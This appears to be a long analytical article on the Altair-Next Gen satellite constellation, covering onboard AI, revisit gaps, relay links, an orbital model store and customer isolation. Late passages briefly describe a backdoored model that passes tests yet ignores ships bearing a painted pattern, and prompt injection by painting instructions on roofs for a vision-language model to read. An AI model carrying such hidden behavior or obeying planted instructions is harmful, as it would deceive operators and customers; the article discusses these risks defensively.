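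Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) trained a model for ESA's Φsat-2 satellite on simulated images before launch and had to adapt the system afterwards. Their paper, *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, distinguishes functional validation, which shows that the software runs on the satellite, from scientific validation, which shows that its answers are right and requires real images from that satellite's own camera. A first alert from Altair-1 would count only as functional validation. To establish how accurate Altair-1's alerts are, Orbitworks would have to compare many of them with ships or fires whose positions it already knows.

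Most on-board AI in space is not yet a regular service. Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing*, call most of it "technology-driven demonstrators" and present Italy's IRIDE program as an attempt to go beyond demonstrations. One group of IRIDE satellites, orbiting at 500 to 600 km, is meant to map wildfire burns with more than 95% accuracy and detect burned areas as small as three hectares.

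Like Altair-Next Gen, IRIDE combines small satellites, on-board AI and government users. It aims to deliver first information minutes to hours after an image is taken. That would be much faster than the European Forest Fire Information System, which takes days, but much slower than Altair-Next Gen's "within seconds". In April 2026, engineers were still working to integrate the on-board model into the service. The targets are not fully comparable, because mapping burned land is less urgent than tracking a ship, but IRIDE, a well-funded public program, has still been considerably more cautious.

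### What happens to the images

The main objection to sending events instead of images is that it can lose whatever nobody thought to look for. A ship detector will ignore an oil slick in the same image and will miss some ships. If the satellite deletes the image, nobody can correct those mistakes or use the image months later to answer a new question.

A satellite can send the alert first and the image later. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes sending short results before the full image archive. In IRIDE, operators can use the on-board result or download the raw data and analyze it on the ground, depending on the urgency and the image quality.

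There are also options between an alert and a full image. Goudemant and colleagues compare several, including a small crop around each ship and every tile that contains at least one ship. Applied to the coast guard's image, with a ship 100 meters long, they compare as follows:

| What the satellite sends | Size | Time at 300 megabits per second | What happens to a ship the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
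| Alert | 1 kilobyte | Under 0.001 seconds | Lost |
| Crop around the detected ship | 0.4 megabytes | 0.01 seconds | Lost |
| Tile with the detected ship | 6.3 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | Kept if it is in the same tile |
| Whole scene | 2,400 megabytes | 64 seconds | Kept |

The satellite can also send the areas around ships in high quality and compress the rest heavily, so a ship the model missed may still be visible. For an alert about one ship, a cropped image of the ship seems a good default, since it adds almost nothing to the transmission time and lets a person see what the model found.

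Storing every image for later is harder. A one-terabyte drive would hold about 400 of these scenes, or roughly ten minutes of continuous imaging. Once the drive was full, the satellite would have to delete old images to make room for new ones, and the downlink is too slow to send them all to the ground first. Onboard storage therefore works well when somebody asks for an image within hours or days, but it does not provide a complete archive.

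Another partial remedy is a model that learns what is normal and flags departures from it, as the system on Φsat-2 does for the sea. It doesn't need an example of every possible problem, so it can catch some events that nobody listed in advance, but it will miss an event that resembles a normal sea.

Altair will still have to send down many ordinary images. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development wants pictures of its building projects, and French institutions are paying for a ground system to process data from the constellation. Developers will also need raw images to test and improve their models, as Szywala and colleagues found. "The event, not the raw imagery" therefore probably describes the urgent alerts but not the whole service. How much customers lose will depend on how long the satellites keep the remaining images and who decides which to delete. The partners have not published rules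 for either.

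## What fifty connected satellites add

A satellite can only analyze what its sensors can see, and a single satellite in low orbit is usually over a different part of the world when an event happens. The partners plan to address this by building more satellites. Hoban called fifty "a threshold", the number at which one of them is always close to an event.

"Close" could mean that a satellite is above the horizon, that it can point a sensor at the place, or that it carries a sensor that works in the light and weather there. The partners' claim is nearly true in the first sense but far from true for cameras and radar.

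### What "close" means

At Altair's planned altitude of 500 km, a satellite is above the horizon for everyone within about 2,450 km of the point directly below it, a circle covering 3.6% of the Earth's surface. If fifty satellites were scattered at random, about 84% of the Earth would have at least one above the horizon at any moment. The fifty circles have a combined area 1.82 times the Earth's surface, but they overlap and leave gaps. A well-planned arrangement would cover more.

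This may be good enough for a radio-frequency receiver, which can pick up a strong signal from far off to the side, but not for a camera. A camera would view the ground near the edge of the circle at a very shallow angle, through a lot of air, from more than 2,500 km away.

Suppose instead that a satellite can tilt its camera up to 45 degrees from the vertical. It can then photograph anywhere within about 520 km of the point below it, a circle that covers 0.17% of the Earth's surface. Fifty such circles cover about 8%, so the chance that any of the satellites can photograph a given place at a random moment is about one in twelve. Keeping every place within reach all the time would take almost 600 satellites if the circles fitted together without overlapping, and more in practice because circles must overlap to leave no gaps.

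Images from the edge of that range are also less detailed, because the ground is farther away and the camera sees it at a slant. A pixel that covers 0.5 by 0.5 meters directly below the satellite would cover about 0.7 by 1.1 meters at 45 degrees. A cargo ship would still show clearly, but a small boat would be harder to identify.

Finally, the satellite in range needs the right sensor. The fleet will mix several kinds of satellite, so not all fifty can handle every request. A coast guard that needs radar because it is night or the bay is under cloud can use only the radar satellites.

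### The revisit gap

The same geometry gives an estimate of the revisit gap, the time between one chance to observe a place and the next. On each orbit, a satellite can observe places up to 520 km to either side of its path, a band that covers about 8.2% of the Earth's surface. It completes 15.2 orbits a day, so it gets an average of 1.25 chances a day to observe any given place. Fifty satellites get about 62 chances a day, or one every 23 minutes on average. Each chance lasts only about two minutes before the satellite moves out of range.

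The average hides differences between places. Satellites in polar orbits pass near the poles on every orbit but spread out toward the equator, where the average gap with fifty satellites is about 36 minutes. The gap also grows in proportion as the number of suitable satellites falls:

| Satellites with the right sensor | Average gap worldwide | Average gap at the equator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 minutes | 36 minutes |
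| 25 | 46 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 10 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 3 hours |

The 45-degree tilt is an assumption, but it agrees well with the only revisit figure Orbitworks has published, which is every three hours for its first ten satellites. The calculation gives the same figure at the equator. If Orbitworks meant a worldwide average, its sensors would need to tilt only about 33 degrees, and fifty satellites would average 36 minutes between visits worldwide. Either way, based on the published figure, the gap for the full fleet would be around half an hour if every satellite can do the job.

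The gap is likely to be much longer for radar. The partners have not published how many of the fifty satellites will carry it. If ten do, the average gap worldwide would be nearly two hours, and somewhat longer in practice because imaging radar looks to the side and cannot image the strip directly below the satellite. SpaceNews reported that Loft won a $50 million French contract in January for a radar constellation called DESIR, but it is unclear whether any of those satellites will count toward the fifty.

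Cameras need daylight and clear skies. Even if all fifty satellites carried one, about half of the 62 daily chances would come at night. Clouds cover roughly two-thirds of the Earth at any time, so an average place would get about ten clear daylight views a day. The number would vary widely by place, since a desert port may be clear for weeks while a northern one stays under cloud.

The gaps between passes would also be uneven. Many observation satellites use orbits that cross each latitude at the same local time every day, which keeps the lighting in their images comparable. If Orbitworks put ten satellites into a single polar orbit of this kind, a place on the equator would still get about eight passes a day, matching the three-hour average, but they would come in two groups of about four. Each group would last less than forty minutes, with more than eleven hours between them. To avoid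 this, Orbitworks has to spread the satellites over several orbital planes, which usually takes more launches or months of maneuvering.

None of these calculations shows a threshold at fifty satellites. With 45-degree sensors, the worldwide average gap is about 1,150 minutes divided by the number of suitable satellites, so going from forty-nine to fifty shortens it by about half a minute. Fifty may still be a commercial threshold if customers will pay for a half-hour gap but not a three-hour one, though the partners have not offered evidence of that.

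### Watching a place and searching for an event

A satellite can also pass within reach of a place without taking an image of it. The band within its reach is more than 1,000 km wide, but a sharp camera records only a narrow strip at a time. The cameras of the Argentine-founded company Satellogic, for instance, have 0.7-meter pixels and cover a strip five kilometers wide, according to eoPortal, an online reference on satellite missions. Somebody therefore has to choose where to point the camera.

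This is easy for a port or strait that a customer wants to watch every day, but much harder for a wildfire that could start anywhere. If fifty satellites each recorded a ten-kilometer-wide strip continuously, together they would cover an area equal to about 60% of the Earth's surface in a day. Night and limited power would reduce that considerably. Satellogic expects to map the world weekly with sixty satellites and needs more than 200 to do it daily.

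Coarser sensors can search faster because they cover wider strips of ground. A thermal sensor doesn't need half-meter pixels to detect a large fire, and a radio receiver can pick up signals from a much larger area than a camera can photograph. Altair-Next Gen's mix of sensors therefore makes any one kind of request harder to answer quickly, but it could make unexpected events easier to find.

### Other fleets

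Satellogic is the best comparison because its fleet is about the same size and already exists. According to eoPortal, the fleet has more than fifty operational satellites at altitudes of 475 to 600 km and can revisit a place up to eight times a day. That is once every three hours on average, the same figure Orbitworks gives for only ten satellites.

Most of the difference probably comes from how far the cameras tilt and whether night passes are counted. Satellogic's cameras tilt up to 25 degrees from the vertical. At 500 km, the same calculation gives fifty such satellites about eighteen passes a day over the equator. Nine of those would be in daylight, close to the published eight. Orbitworks' figure for ten satellites fits the calculation only if it includes passes at night, when the optical camera is of little use. The ten satellites would make about four daylight passes a day.

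The Japanese radar company iQPS has a more ambitious target of observing almost anywhere in the world every ten minutes on average with 36 satellites, according to *Inter-Satellite Data Relay Service* (Trachtman, 2024), a presentation for the communications company Addvalue. With 45-degree sensors and polar orbits, the worldwide average would be 32 minutes. To reach ten minutes only by looking farther sideways, the satellites would have to tilt their radar about 67 degrees, producing very oblique images.

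Covering less of the world would also shorten the gap. If all fifty Altair-Next Gen satellites flew in orbits tilted 45 degrees to the equator, the average gap at 35 degrees latitude, roughly that of Crete, would fall to about 15 minutes. But the satellites couldn't observe places beyond about 50 degrees latitude, including most of northern Europe. Because the fleet is supposed to serve European governments, only some of its satellites could use these orbits.

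### How the satellites are connected

Amir described the fleet as fifty "connected" computers. In the simplest arrangement, each satellite connects only to ground stations, and a message from one satellite to another waits until both have passed over a station. In the earlier example with a single polar antenna, an alert could wait up to 85 minutes, so the partners would usually be unable to deliver alerts within seconds, as they promised.

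Satellites can also connect directly to each other by radio or laser. They need a clear line of sight, so two satellites at an altitude of 500 km must be within about 4,600 km of each other to keep the beam above most of the atmosphere. Ten satellites evenly spaced around one orbit would be about 4,250 km apart, just close enough to form a ring. An alert could then travel around the ring to whichever satellite was over a ground station. Each satellite would need equipment that can keep pointing at its neighbors. Five of these rings would use all fifty satellites.

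The third option is to send messages through another operator's communications satellites. Geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, high enough for a few of them to cover almost all of a low satellite's orbit. They stay above the same point on the equator, so they are always in contact with their own ground stations. An observation satellite can send a message up to one of them, which relays it to Earth.

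Altair-Next Gen will probably use this option, at least for alerts. Loft Orbital's *From One Satellite to Constellations* (2026) promises "always-on connectivity" for the first Altair satellites. Its *AI in Space, Made Simple* (2025) says the company already flies real-time relay antennas for this purpose, and the data-flow diagram shows a geostationary satellite. Loft Orbital has also bought several terminals for Addvalue's Inter-satellite Data Relay Service (IDRS), according to Inmarsat's *Space Made Simple*. The first was for YAM-6, a Loft satellite launched in 2023.

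SpaceNews, however, wrote that each Altair satellite will carry "inter-satellite links", which would normally suggest direct connections within the fleet. But a link to a geostationary relay is also a link between satellites, and Inmarsat used almost the same phrase for the "intersatellite link for persistent access" on Loft's satellites. The two reports may therefore refer to the same kind of equipment. Loft could still add direct links to later satellites.

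BlackSky's satellites may be able to use the same relay. Via Satellite (2023) reported that BlackSky was building IDRS into its next-generation design, presumably the Gen-3 model it will supply to the program. If so, satellites from the two manufacturers would be easier to run as one fleet, because both could exchange messages through an existing network.

### Delay and bandwidth

IDRS runs over geostationary satellites that Viasat, an American company, took over from Inmarsat. Trachtman gives an end-to-end delay of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the relay and back down, and the network accounts for the rest. A satellite can stay connected for up to 99% of its orbit, with interruptions of about 20 seconds when it switches from one geostationary satellite to another.

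The lightest terminal weighs about 700 grams with its antenna, so it would take up very little of an Altair satellite's 85 kg payload. The service began commercial operation in 2020, and Trachtman counted 22 satellites using it in 2024. In August 2026, Viasat agreed to offer it to American government customers (Viasat, 2026).

The main limitation is bandwidth. Neither Loft Orbital nor Trachtman gives a data rate, but Loft calls the connection "low-bandwidth" and compares its alerts, which contain coordinates, a time and a confidence level, to SMS messages. Trachtman suggests using the service for small amounts of valuable data, including thumbnail images.

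At an illustrative relay speed of 100 kilobits per second, a one-kilobyte alert would take less than a tenth of a second to send, plus the network delay. The 0.4-megabyte image crop for checking the coast guard's ship would take 32 seconds. The whole 2.4-gigabyte scene would take more than two days, so it would still have to wait for a ground station. "Always-on connectivity" is therefore realistic for alerts and perhaps small pictures, but an analyst who wants to see the surrounding area may wait as long as before.

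Viasat's *From data relay dilemma to certainty* describes a separate high-capacity relay service alongside the low-rate one. In 2024 Viasat chose Loft as a partner for a real-time relay demonstration, part of Viasat's work under a $53 million NASA award, according to SatNews' *Viasat selects Loft Orbital for a NASA Communications Services Project* (2024). The Altair-Next Gen partners have not announced a high-capacity relay for the project.

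Operators can also use the relay to send a satellite new commands at almost any time, without waiting for it to pass over an antenna. This may matter as much as the fast alerts. Each terminal has its own network address, so satellites on opposite sides of the Earth can exchange messages too. This would connect the fifty computers, but a link suited to text messages is far too slow to make them work as one large computer.

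### How one satellite can direct another

With these messages, a detection by one satellite can determine where another points its sensor. Engineers call this tipping and cueing, and Loft's Alex Greenberg told SpaceNews that it is one use of the AI applications on Altair.

Suppose a radio receiver on one satellite picks up a ship's radar in an area where no ship is broadcasting its position. The satellite sends a rough estimate of the signal's origin through the relay. Planning software then works out which satellite with a suitable camera or radar will reach the area first and commands it to take an image. That satellite runs a ship detector on the image and sends an alert if it finds something. The two messages take only a few seconds, so almost all of the delay is the wait for the second satellite to reach the area.

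In Loft Orbital's version, a user would give an instruction such as "Watch these sea lanes for dark ships", meaning ships that have switched off their identification signals. The software would then choose the sensors and divide the listening, imaging and follow-up among several satellites.

If the next suitable satellite arrives 23 minutes later, a ship traveling at 15 knots will have moved about 11 km, more than the width of the coast guard's image. The second satellite would have to photograph a larger area or predict the ship's course. If only ten satellites have the right sensor, the ship could have moved more than 50 km before one arrives.

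Satellites that fly close together avoid this problem. eoPortal describes an earlier plan for at least sixteen satellites in pairs, each with one radar and one optical satellite, so that one could cue the other. If the second satellite follows a minute behind the first, the ship will have moved less than 500 meters. But both satellites pass over the same places at almost the same time, so the second does little to shorten the revisit gap. Fifty satellites in twenty-five pairs would bring a pair within range about every 46 minutes, instead of a single satellite every 23. Mohib's talk of "groups" would fit either arrangement.

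Each of the first ten Altair satellites can do some of this alone because it carries several sensors. Arab News' *UAE enters space manufacturing era with Orbitworks’ sovereign capability* reported that when one sensor detects activity of interest, the same satellite will automatically take a detailed image. A satellite that picks up a radio signal from a source 1,000 km ahead has more than two minutes before it passes over that source, which should be enough time to turn and focus. In such cases, fifty satellites provide more opportunities to observe, but cooperation between them adds little.

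Loft appears to have described cooperation between its satellites but not yet demonstrated it. The closest thing to a test is a NASA project called Federated Autonomous MEasurement, for which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory is flying AI software on Loft's satellites. Demonstrations were due to begin in June 2026, with more in 2027 and 2028, according to APSCC (2026), the Asia-Pacific satellite industry association. The announced aim is to validate the software in orbit, and it would be good evidence for the partners' plan if one satellite successfully redirected another. The ship detections that CogniSAT-XE2 sent through another satellite tested only message delivery, since the second satellite did not have to look for the ship.

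### What "within seconds" can mean

With a relay, an alert could plausibly arrive less than ten seconds after the image is taken, or about half a minute after if the satellite is switching between relays. The network takes up to 1.5 seconds, and analyzing the coast guard's scene could take around seven if Loft's software is as fast as the best test results.

It does not follow that the user gets an alert within seconds of the event. A satellite first has to come within range. The average wait is about half the revisit gap if the passes are evenly spaced and roughly the whole gap if they come at random, so the starting point changes the result enormously:

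| When the clock starts | Average time to an alert, fifty suitable satellites | Average time to an alert, ten suitable satellites |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite takes the image | About 10 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| An event begins at a place the fleet is watching | 12 to 23 minutes | 1 to 2 hours |
| An event begins where no satellite has orders to look | Possibly days | Possibly days |

These are worldwide averages for 45-degree sensors, and the estimates for a watched place assume a satellite observes it on every pass. They also assume the weather doesn't matter, which is reasonable for radar but not for a camera. The last row applies to sharp cameras, but a wide thermal or radio sensor could find some events much sooner.

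The wait for a new request is about the same as for an event at a watched place, because the relay delivers the command almost immediately. If passes are randomly timed, the chance that a suitable satellite could observe the location within five minutes is about 25% with fifty satellites and about 6% with ten. The promise of results within minutes of a command, which The National reported for the first ten satellites, therefore holds only when one happens to be nearby.

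The British company Open Cosmos makes a more cautious promise for a similar system. Its OpenConstellation 1.0 combines on-board AI with direct links between satellites, according to Computer Weekly. GeoConnexion's *Open Cosmos takes Earth observation into near real time with OpenConstellation 1.0* reports that the system should deliver images in under four hours and intelligence in as little as 30 minutes. The article describes these times as shortening the delay between a customer's request and the answer, so they include the wait for a satellite.

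How much that wait matters depends on the event. A wildfire usually burns for hours, so an alert 23 minutes after it starts could still be very valuable if no one on the ground has reported it. A ship at anchor will probably still be there on the next pass. But a smuggler's speedboat at 40 knots can cover 28 km in 23 minutes, so it could enter a bay, unload and leave before a satellite had a chance to see it.

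## The LLM store: choosing and running models in orbit

When one of the fifty satellites passes over a bay, the AI model it runs determines what it can report. Altair-Next Gen's customers would choose that model from the partners' store. Hoban called the store an "AI application store", and Amir described it as a central "LLM store" of open-source models.

### Open models and Mistral's part

None of the partners said in Paris that the models would be open. Their announcement, as Gulf Industry printed it, includes no license terms. Amir may have been thinking of Mistral, which became known for open-weight models, but Mistral also sells models whose weights it does not release. Mistral's website gives its mission as making frontier AI "open to all", which could just mean available to everyone.

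The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source AI, requires more than open weights. A model must also come with its training code, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent, and a license that permits any use. Google's Gemma 3, which Loft has flown on one of its satellites, is open-weight, but its license prohibits certain uses, which is enough to keep it from meeting the definition.

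An orbital store could also offer closed models. Only the satellite needs a copy of the model, so a developer could give Loft a private copy under contract. Open weights would still help customers, who could try the same model on their own computers before paying for time in orbit.

Mistral's on-board models are meant to take instructions in ordinary language, power services in the store and "reason" about what the satellites observe. The partners did not give the number of models, their sizes, a price or a date for the first one in orbit. Mistral's agreement with Airbus in May was more specific in one respect, since it guarantees Airbus influence over Mistral's product roadmap. Olivier (2026) announced in the headline, *Mistral met son IA en orbite avec Loft Orbital*, that Mistral was putting its AI into orbit, but wrote in the first line that this would happen "soon".

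The partners also say Mistral will bring "frontier AI" to space, a term that usually means the largest and most capable models. Those won't fit on the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, the type of computer on Loft's most advanced test satellite, which has at most 64 gigabytes of memory. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Mistral will almost certainly have to supply small models.

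### Which kind of model suits a satellite

The store could sell three kinds of model. A detector finds objects from a fixed list, such as ships, and returns their positions. A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words, so a coast guard could ask for "two ships side by side" even if nobody had trained a detector to find that. A text-only language model can't take images.

A vision-language model's flexibility requires a lot of computing. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on two satellites running a two-billion-parameter model, a typical three-minute session covered only eight images. At that rate, the 400 tiles in the coast guard's scene would take two and a half hours if each took as long as one image. The small wildfire model that Thales Alenia Space's engineers timed would need about seven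 seconds. Smaller tiles would narrow this more than thousandfold gap but not close it.

General models are also worse at finding objects. *VISO* introduces a language-guided satellite detector that concentrates on known objects and skips empty background. Even without that shortcut, it beat leading vision-language models by 34.1% in average precision, a standard score for detectors, on objects it had no specific training for, and it needed 27 times less computation. A detector of this kind is the better product for searching the open ocean.

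The choice of model also depends on the type of sensor. Developers train most vision-language models on ordinary color photographs, but Altair's satellites also collect infrared, hyperspectral and radio data. An engineer can turn three infrared bands into a false-color picture that such a model will accept, though the model may misinterpret the colors. Raw radio signals need a different kind of model.

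A text-only model is the hardest to justify running in orbit. It could turn a user's request into commands or summarize a detector's results, but both jobs involve so little data that a computer on the ground could do them over the relay link. It would be useful on board mainly when the satellite has to decide something without contact with the ground. The name "LLM store" is misleading if it suggests chatbots. It would be sensible to run a detector on every image and have a vision-language model examine only the few crops that contain something.

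### The NASA test on YAM-9

Loft has already flown a vision-language model, in the test with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that the partners call a world first. The satellite, YAM-9, reached orbit on November 28, 2025, with missions for several customers (Loft Orbital, *YAM-9*, 2025). It carries a Jetson AGX Orin, according to Fernholz's *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (2026).

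On April 16, 2026, JPL's software ran Gemma 3 on that computer. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), the team's paper, reports that the model classified each scene, described it and answered an operator's follow-up questions. The software has three parts, which coordinate the work, analyze images and handle the dialogue. The engineers used Gemma unmodified but had to strip down the surrounding software to save memory. According to Fernholz, the model picked out places where the natural environment meets human development and identified infrastructure around railway hubs, as the engineers had asked.

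The main practical advance is that an operator can change the model's job more easily. According to a passage of the paper quoted in ScienceAlert's *This AI satellite can identify what it sees from space*, a new target used to require new command sequences, another round of software validation and an upload of new programs, but now requires only a new prompt. These prompts changed what the model looked for in an image. The partners' claim that a user can task the satellite in plain language is broader, at least if "task" includes pointing the camera.

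The accuracy figure comes from a ground test in which Gemma put 88.16% of 7,960 benchmark images into the right category, such as beach, mountain or residential area. The team then tested the software on a flatsat, a set of satellite electronics laid out on a bench. The system had made only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert published its article. These are useful evidence that it works on new, uncorrected images without any training on YAM-9's camera, but almost no evidence of how often it is right, since a model that is wrong half the time would still get both right one time in four. Labeling a scene "beach" is also much easier than finding a small boat in it.

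The researchers called their findings a "feasibility result", partly because they had not tested malicious prompts. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* makes a much stronger claim, citing work by NASA and two companies as proof that Gemma can do "complex reasoning" in extreme environments. For the NASA test, at least, the researchers' description fits the evidence better.

#### Was it a world first?

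Google's other two examples are the startups Satlyt and Starcloud. Starcloud had already reported running the language model Gemma on its first satellite in December 2025, four months before the NASA test, but its published examples were text exchanges that did not involve images from the satellite's own camera.

A large, general-purpose image model had also run in orbit before it. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025) describes sending one to the International Space Station and running it there. That model works with images but not language. In a NASA article about sending such models to orbit, Du presented natural-language conversation with satellites as something for the future.

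The JPL team's claim is narrower than the partners'. As far as the team knows, this was the first time a vision-language model processed images and text entirely aboard a satellite in orbit. Huang and colleagues call theirs the first academic work to deploy and "sustain" such a model in orbit, but they published in October and don't claim to have done so before April. Someone may have run one earlier without disclosing it. Fernholz asked Kepler Communications, which operates the largest group of GPUs in space, whether it had run such models, and the company declined to answer because of confidentiality agreements with its partners. The safest wording is therefore "first publicly reported", and that claim is well supported.

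### From choosing a model to testing it

Loft already sells something close to the store under the name "virtual missions", in which customers run software on a Loft satellite without supplying hardware. Bremond (2025) wrote in *Inside Loft Orbital* that customers could deploy their own AI models this way. Segal lists several customers who have signed up for virtual missions or flown software. Little Place Labs arranged to put a ship-monitoring application on the satellite YAM-6, and Scientific Systems Company demonstrated target recognition on YAM-3 for the US Space Development Agency.

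In a virtual mission, Loft and the customer first work out which sensors, processors and radio links the job needs. A store would instead have to put most of that information in a listing. To choose a ship detector, the coast guard would need to know which camera it works with, how small a ship it can find and how often it raises false alarms.

Loft's customers build and test their applications in Ultimate Edge, a development environment that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then test them again on a virtual test bench that simulates the satellite. The provider of an application in the store could do this once for all customers.

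Ground tests can fail to show how badly a model will perform in orbit. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team updated the cloud detector on SpIRIT, a small satellite in orbit. The update raised the detector's F1 score by 0.871. Since the maximum is 1, the original model can't have scored above 0.129 on the test images. It also did no better than chance at ranking cloudy images above clear ones. The partners would need to repeat their tests with images from each type of Altair camera before listing a model.

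Prompts need testing too. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of the prompt materially affected how well a model found the parts of a spacecraft. If the coast guard can change its prompt in seconds, as in the NASA test, it can make a reliable application unreliable just as quickly. Trying each new prompt on old images on the ground would be a simple precaution.

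### Uploading it

Suppose the coast guard picks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the file is 28 gigabits, or 3.5 gigabytes. (Real files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors.) The partners have not published an uplink rate, so suppose it is 1 megabit per second.

| What the operator sends | Size | Contact time at 1 megabit per second | Ten-minute passes |
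|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt | 1 kilobyte | Under 0.01 seconds | 1 |
| An adapter | 50 megabytes | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 1 |
| The 7-billion-parameter model | 3.5 gigabytes | 7 hours 47 minutes | 47 |

With one antenna near a pole and one pass per orbit, 47 passes take about three days. Sending the model to all fifty satellites would need 389 hours of contact in total. An uplink ten times as fast would cut the 47 passes per satellite to five, which is manageable for a model that stays on board for months. Whether a large update is practical depends on the link and the size of the model. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion* treats multi-gigabyte updates as impractical, but Du and colleagues sent their image model up after launch.

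Operators can avoid most of the problem by sending up an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a larger model for a particular job, such as recognizing fishing boats in infrared images. An adapter works only with the exact model it was built for, so that model must already be on the satellite. Orbitworks could load a few general models at the factory and send up adapters and prompts later. SpIRIT's team updated the satellite's cloud detector without sending up any new weights.

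### Scheduling and running it

Once the model is on board, the coast guard needs time on the satellite. Two customers can run different models on the same image, one looking for ships and the other for oil. But if they want images of two places far apart during the same pass, the camera can capture only one. Hoban's promise that one constellation will serve many programs at once is therefore easier to keep for computing than for pointing sensors. The partners have not published any rules on whose requests take priority.

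A vision-language model handles a request in two stages, and different parts of the computer limit each. While the model reads images, the limit is mostly how much arithmetic the processor can do. While it writes, the limit is usually memory. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and for each token the processor has to read practically all of the model's parameters from memory. This gives a simple ceiling:

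tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The AGX Orin can read about 205 gigabytes per second. Dividing that by the model's 3.5 gigabytes gives a ceiling of about 58 tokens per second, and real speeds are lower. At 58 tokens per second, a 20-token alert would take a third of a second, and a 200-word description, or roughly 270 tokens, would take almost five seconds. A model twice the size would take twice as long. Short alerts therefore save time on the satellite as well as on the radio link.

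The ceiling applies to one request at a time. If ten customers query the same model, the computer can read the parameters once and produce the next token for all ten, but it can't do this for ten different models. The operator would therefore do best with a few shared models and many adapters and prompts, so the store will probably look less like a phone's app store than Mohib's comparison suggested.

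Power and heat are harder to plan around. In *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*, Google DeepMind reports tests of a small Gemma 4 model on a Jetson Orin Nano, a less powerful computer than YAM-9's. The model used about 4 gigabytes of memory, drew about 11 watts and warmed the system by only 3 to 5 degrees Celsius. Huang and colleagues had much more trouble with heat in orbit. On one of their satellites, the computer's housing warmed from 45 degrees to its 55-degree limit in 48 seconds, and the satellite cut the power. Du and colleagues also had thermal shutdowns on the Space Station under heavy use.

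A shutdown erases everything in working memory, so a model normally has to start over. Huang and colleagues wrote software that regularly saves the model's progress to a drive and resumes from there. They tested it over 72 hours with 25 requests on each of two satellites. Each request included a large set of images and required a short written answer. Shutdowns interrupted 41 of the 50 requests a total of 91 times, but every request finished. In a comparison run without the software, the model lost its work at every shutdown and was still reading its images at the end of its third session.

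Altair's satellites may have better cooling. But if they behave like these two, a quick ship detector could finish before the computer overheats, while a vision-language model that has to process many images might need several attempts. In that case, it could not answer "within seconds" even with a perfect radio link.

### Paying for it and taking it off

The partners have not published prices. Segal reports that customers who put their own hardware on a shared satellite pay Loft only for the resources they use, and Loft could charge for models the same way. But if the coast guard pays by the second of computing time, it will want to know who pays when a shutdown forces the satellite to repeat work. Charging per alert would be simple but would reward the provider for false alarms. A price per analyzed image seems fairest for a detector, because the customer can predict the cost and the provider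 gains nothing from extra alerts.

When the job ends, the operator has to delete the coast guard's adapter, prompts, images and any saved progress, all of which may remain on the drive. The general model can stay for other customers. Since the coast guard can't inspect a drive in orbit, it would need some other assurance that its files are gone. One common method is to encrypt each customer's files with a separate key and destroy the key at the end, which makes any remaining copies unreadable.

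### Keeping customers apart

The coast guard may share its satellite with a shipping company, a foreign ministry and a navy. Each would want to hide its images, and often its questions, from the others. A rival that saw an adapter trained on one type of submarine would know what the adapter's owner is looking for.

Cloud companies deal with this by running each customer's software in its own container or virtual machine, which can reach only the files and network connections the operator allows. The same approach works on a satellite, but with less computing power to spare. One program can also leave data in GPU memory that the next might read, so the safest method is to let customers use the GPU one at a time and clear its memory between them. This is slower than answering ten customers together, so operators might reserve it for sensitive users.

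Isolating customers from one another does not protect them from the operator, who controls the computer, distributes the keys unless customers hold their own, and sees every request for the camera. The schedule can also leak information, since a navy that repeatedly finds the satellites busy over a certain strait can guess that somebody else is watching it. The partners have not explained how they would handle these risks. Loft does have experience with sharing, and NASA evidently trusts it with some of the agency's software. Loft Orbital (2026) presented its latest agreement with JPL as a model for hosting government AI on commercial satellites.

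The other danger is the model itself. A faulty model can crash or use too much power, though a test bench should catch most such problems. A malicious one could pass every test and then ignore any ship with a certain pattern painted on its deck. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) proposes that the ground send each updated model in a signed package with its version and test records, and that the satellite check the package before using it. The signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the approved model has no hidden behavior of this kind.

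The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters for inspection. An inspector with only the weights has billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. With the training code and good information about the data, the inspector has at least some chance of finding out how a hidden behavior got in, and could in principle train a clean version. If the partners want governments to trust models from several providers, asking those providers for their training records would help more than asking them to publish weights.

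A hostile user could also attack through the prompt, which the JPL team did not test. In theory, someone on the ground could attack a vision-language model by painting instructions on a roof for it to read. This would cost little but be conspicuous, because with half-meter pixels the letters would have to be several meters high.

Several parties could refuse a model. Loft can turn down a virtual mission at the first step, when it works out the details with the customer, and the satellite's operator can presumably stop any program that endangers the satellite. A developer can refuse certain uses through its license, as Google does with Gemma. Governments may have a say, depending on who controls the constellation. The partners have not named the company that will run the store or published a way to appeal its decisions. A coast guard that comes to depend on a model would want its contract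 to name that company, provide a way to appeal, and promise that nobody will replace the model without notice.

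## Whether the constellation is a data center

Amir called Altair-Next Gen an orbital data center, while Via Satellite, a satellite industry publication, called it an "AI constellation". Both names can be right, depending on how "data center" is defined.

### A loose and a strict definition

An orbital data center is better defined, loosely, as computers in orbit that several users can rent. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* describes orbital data centers as networks of low-orbit satellites with hardware that can store and process data for AI. That is too broad to be much use, since it would include any observation fleet with an onboard processor, even one that only its owner can use.

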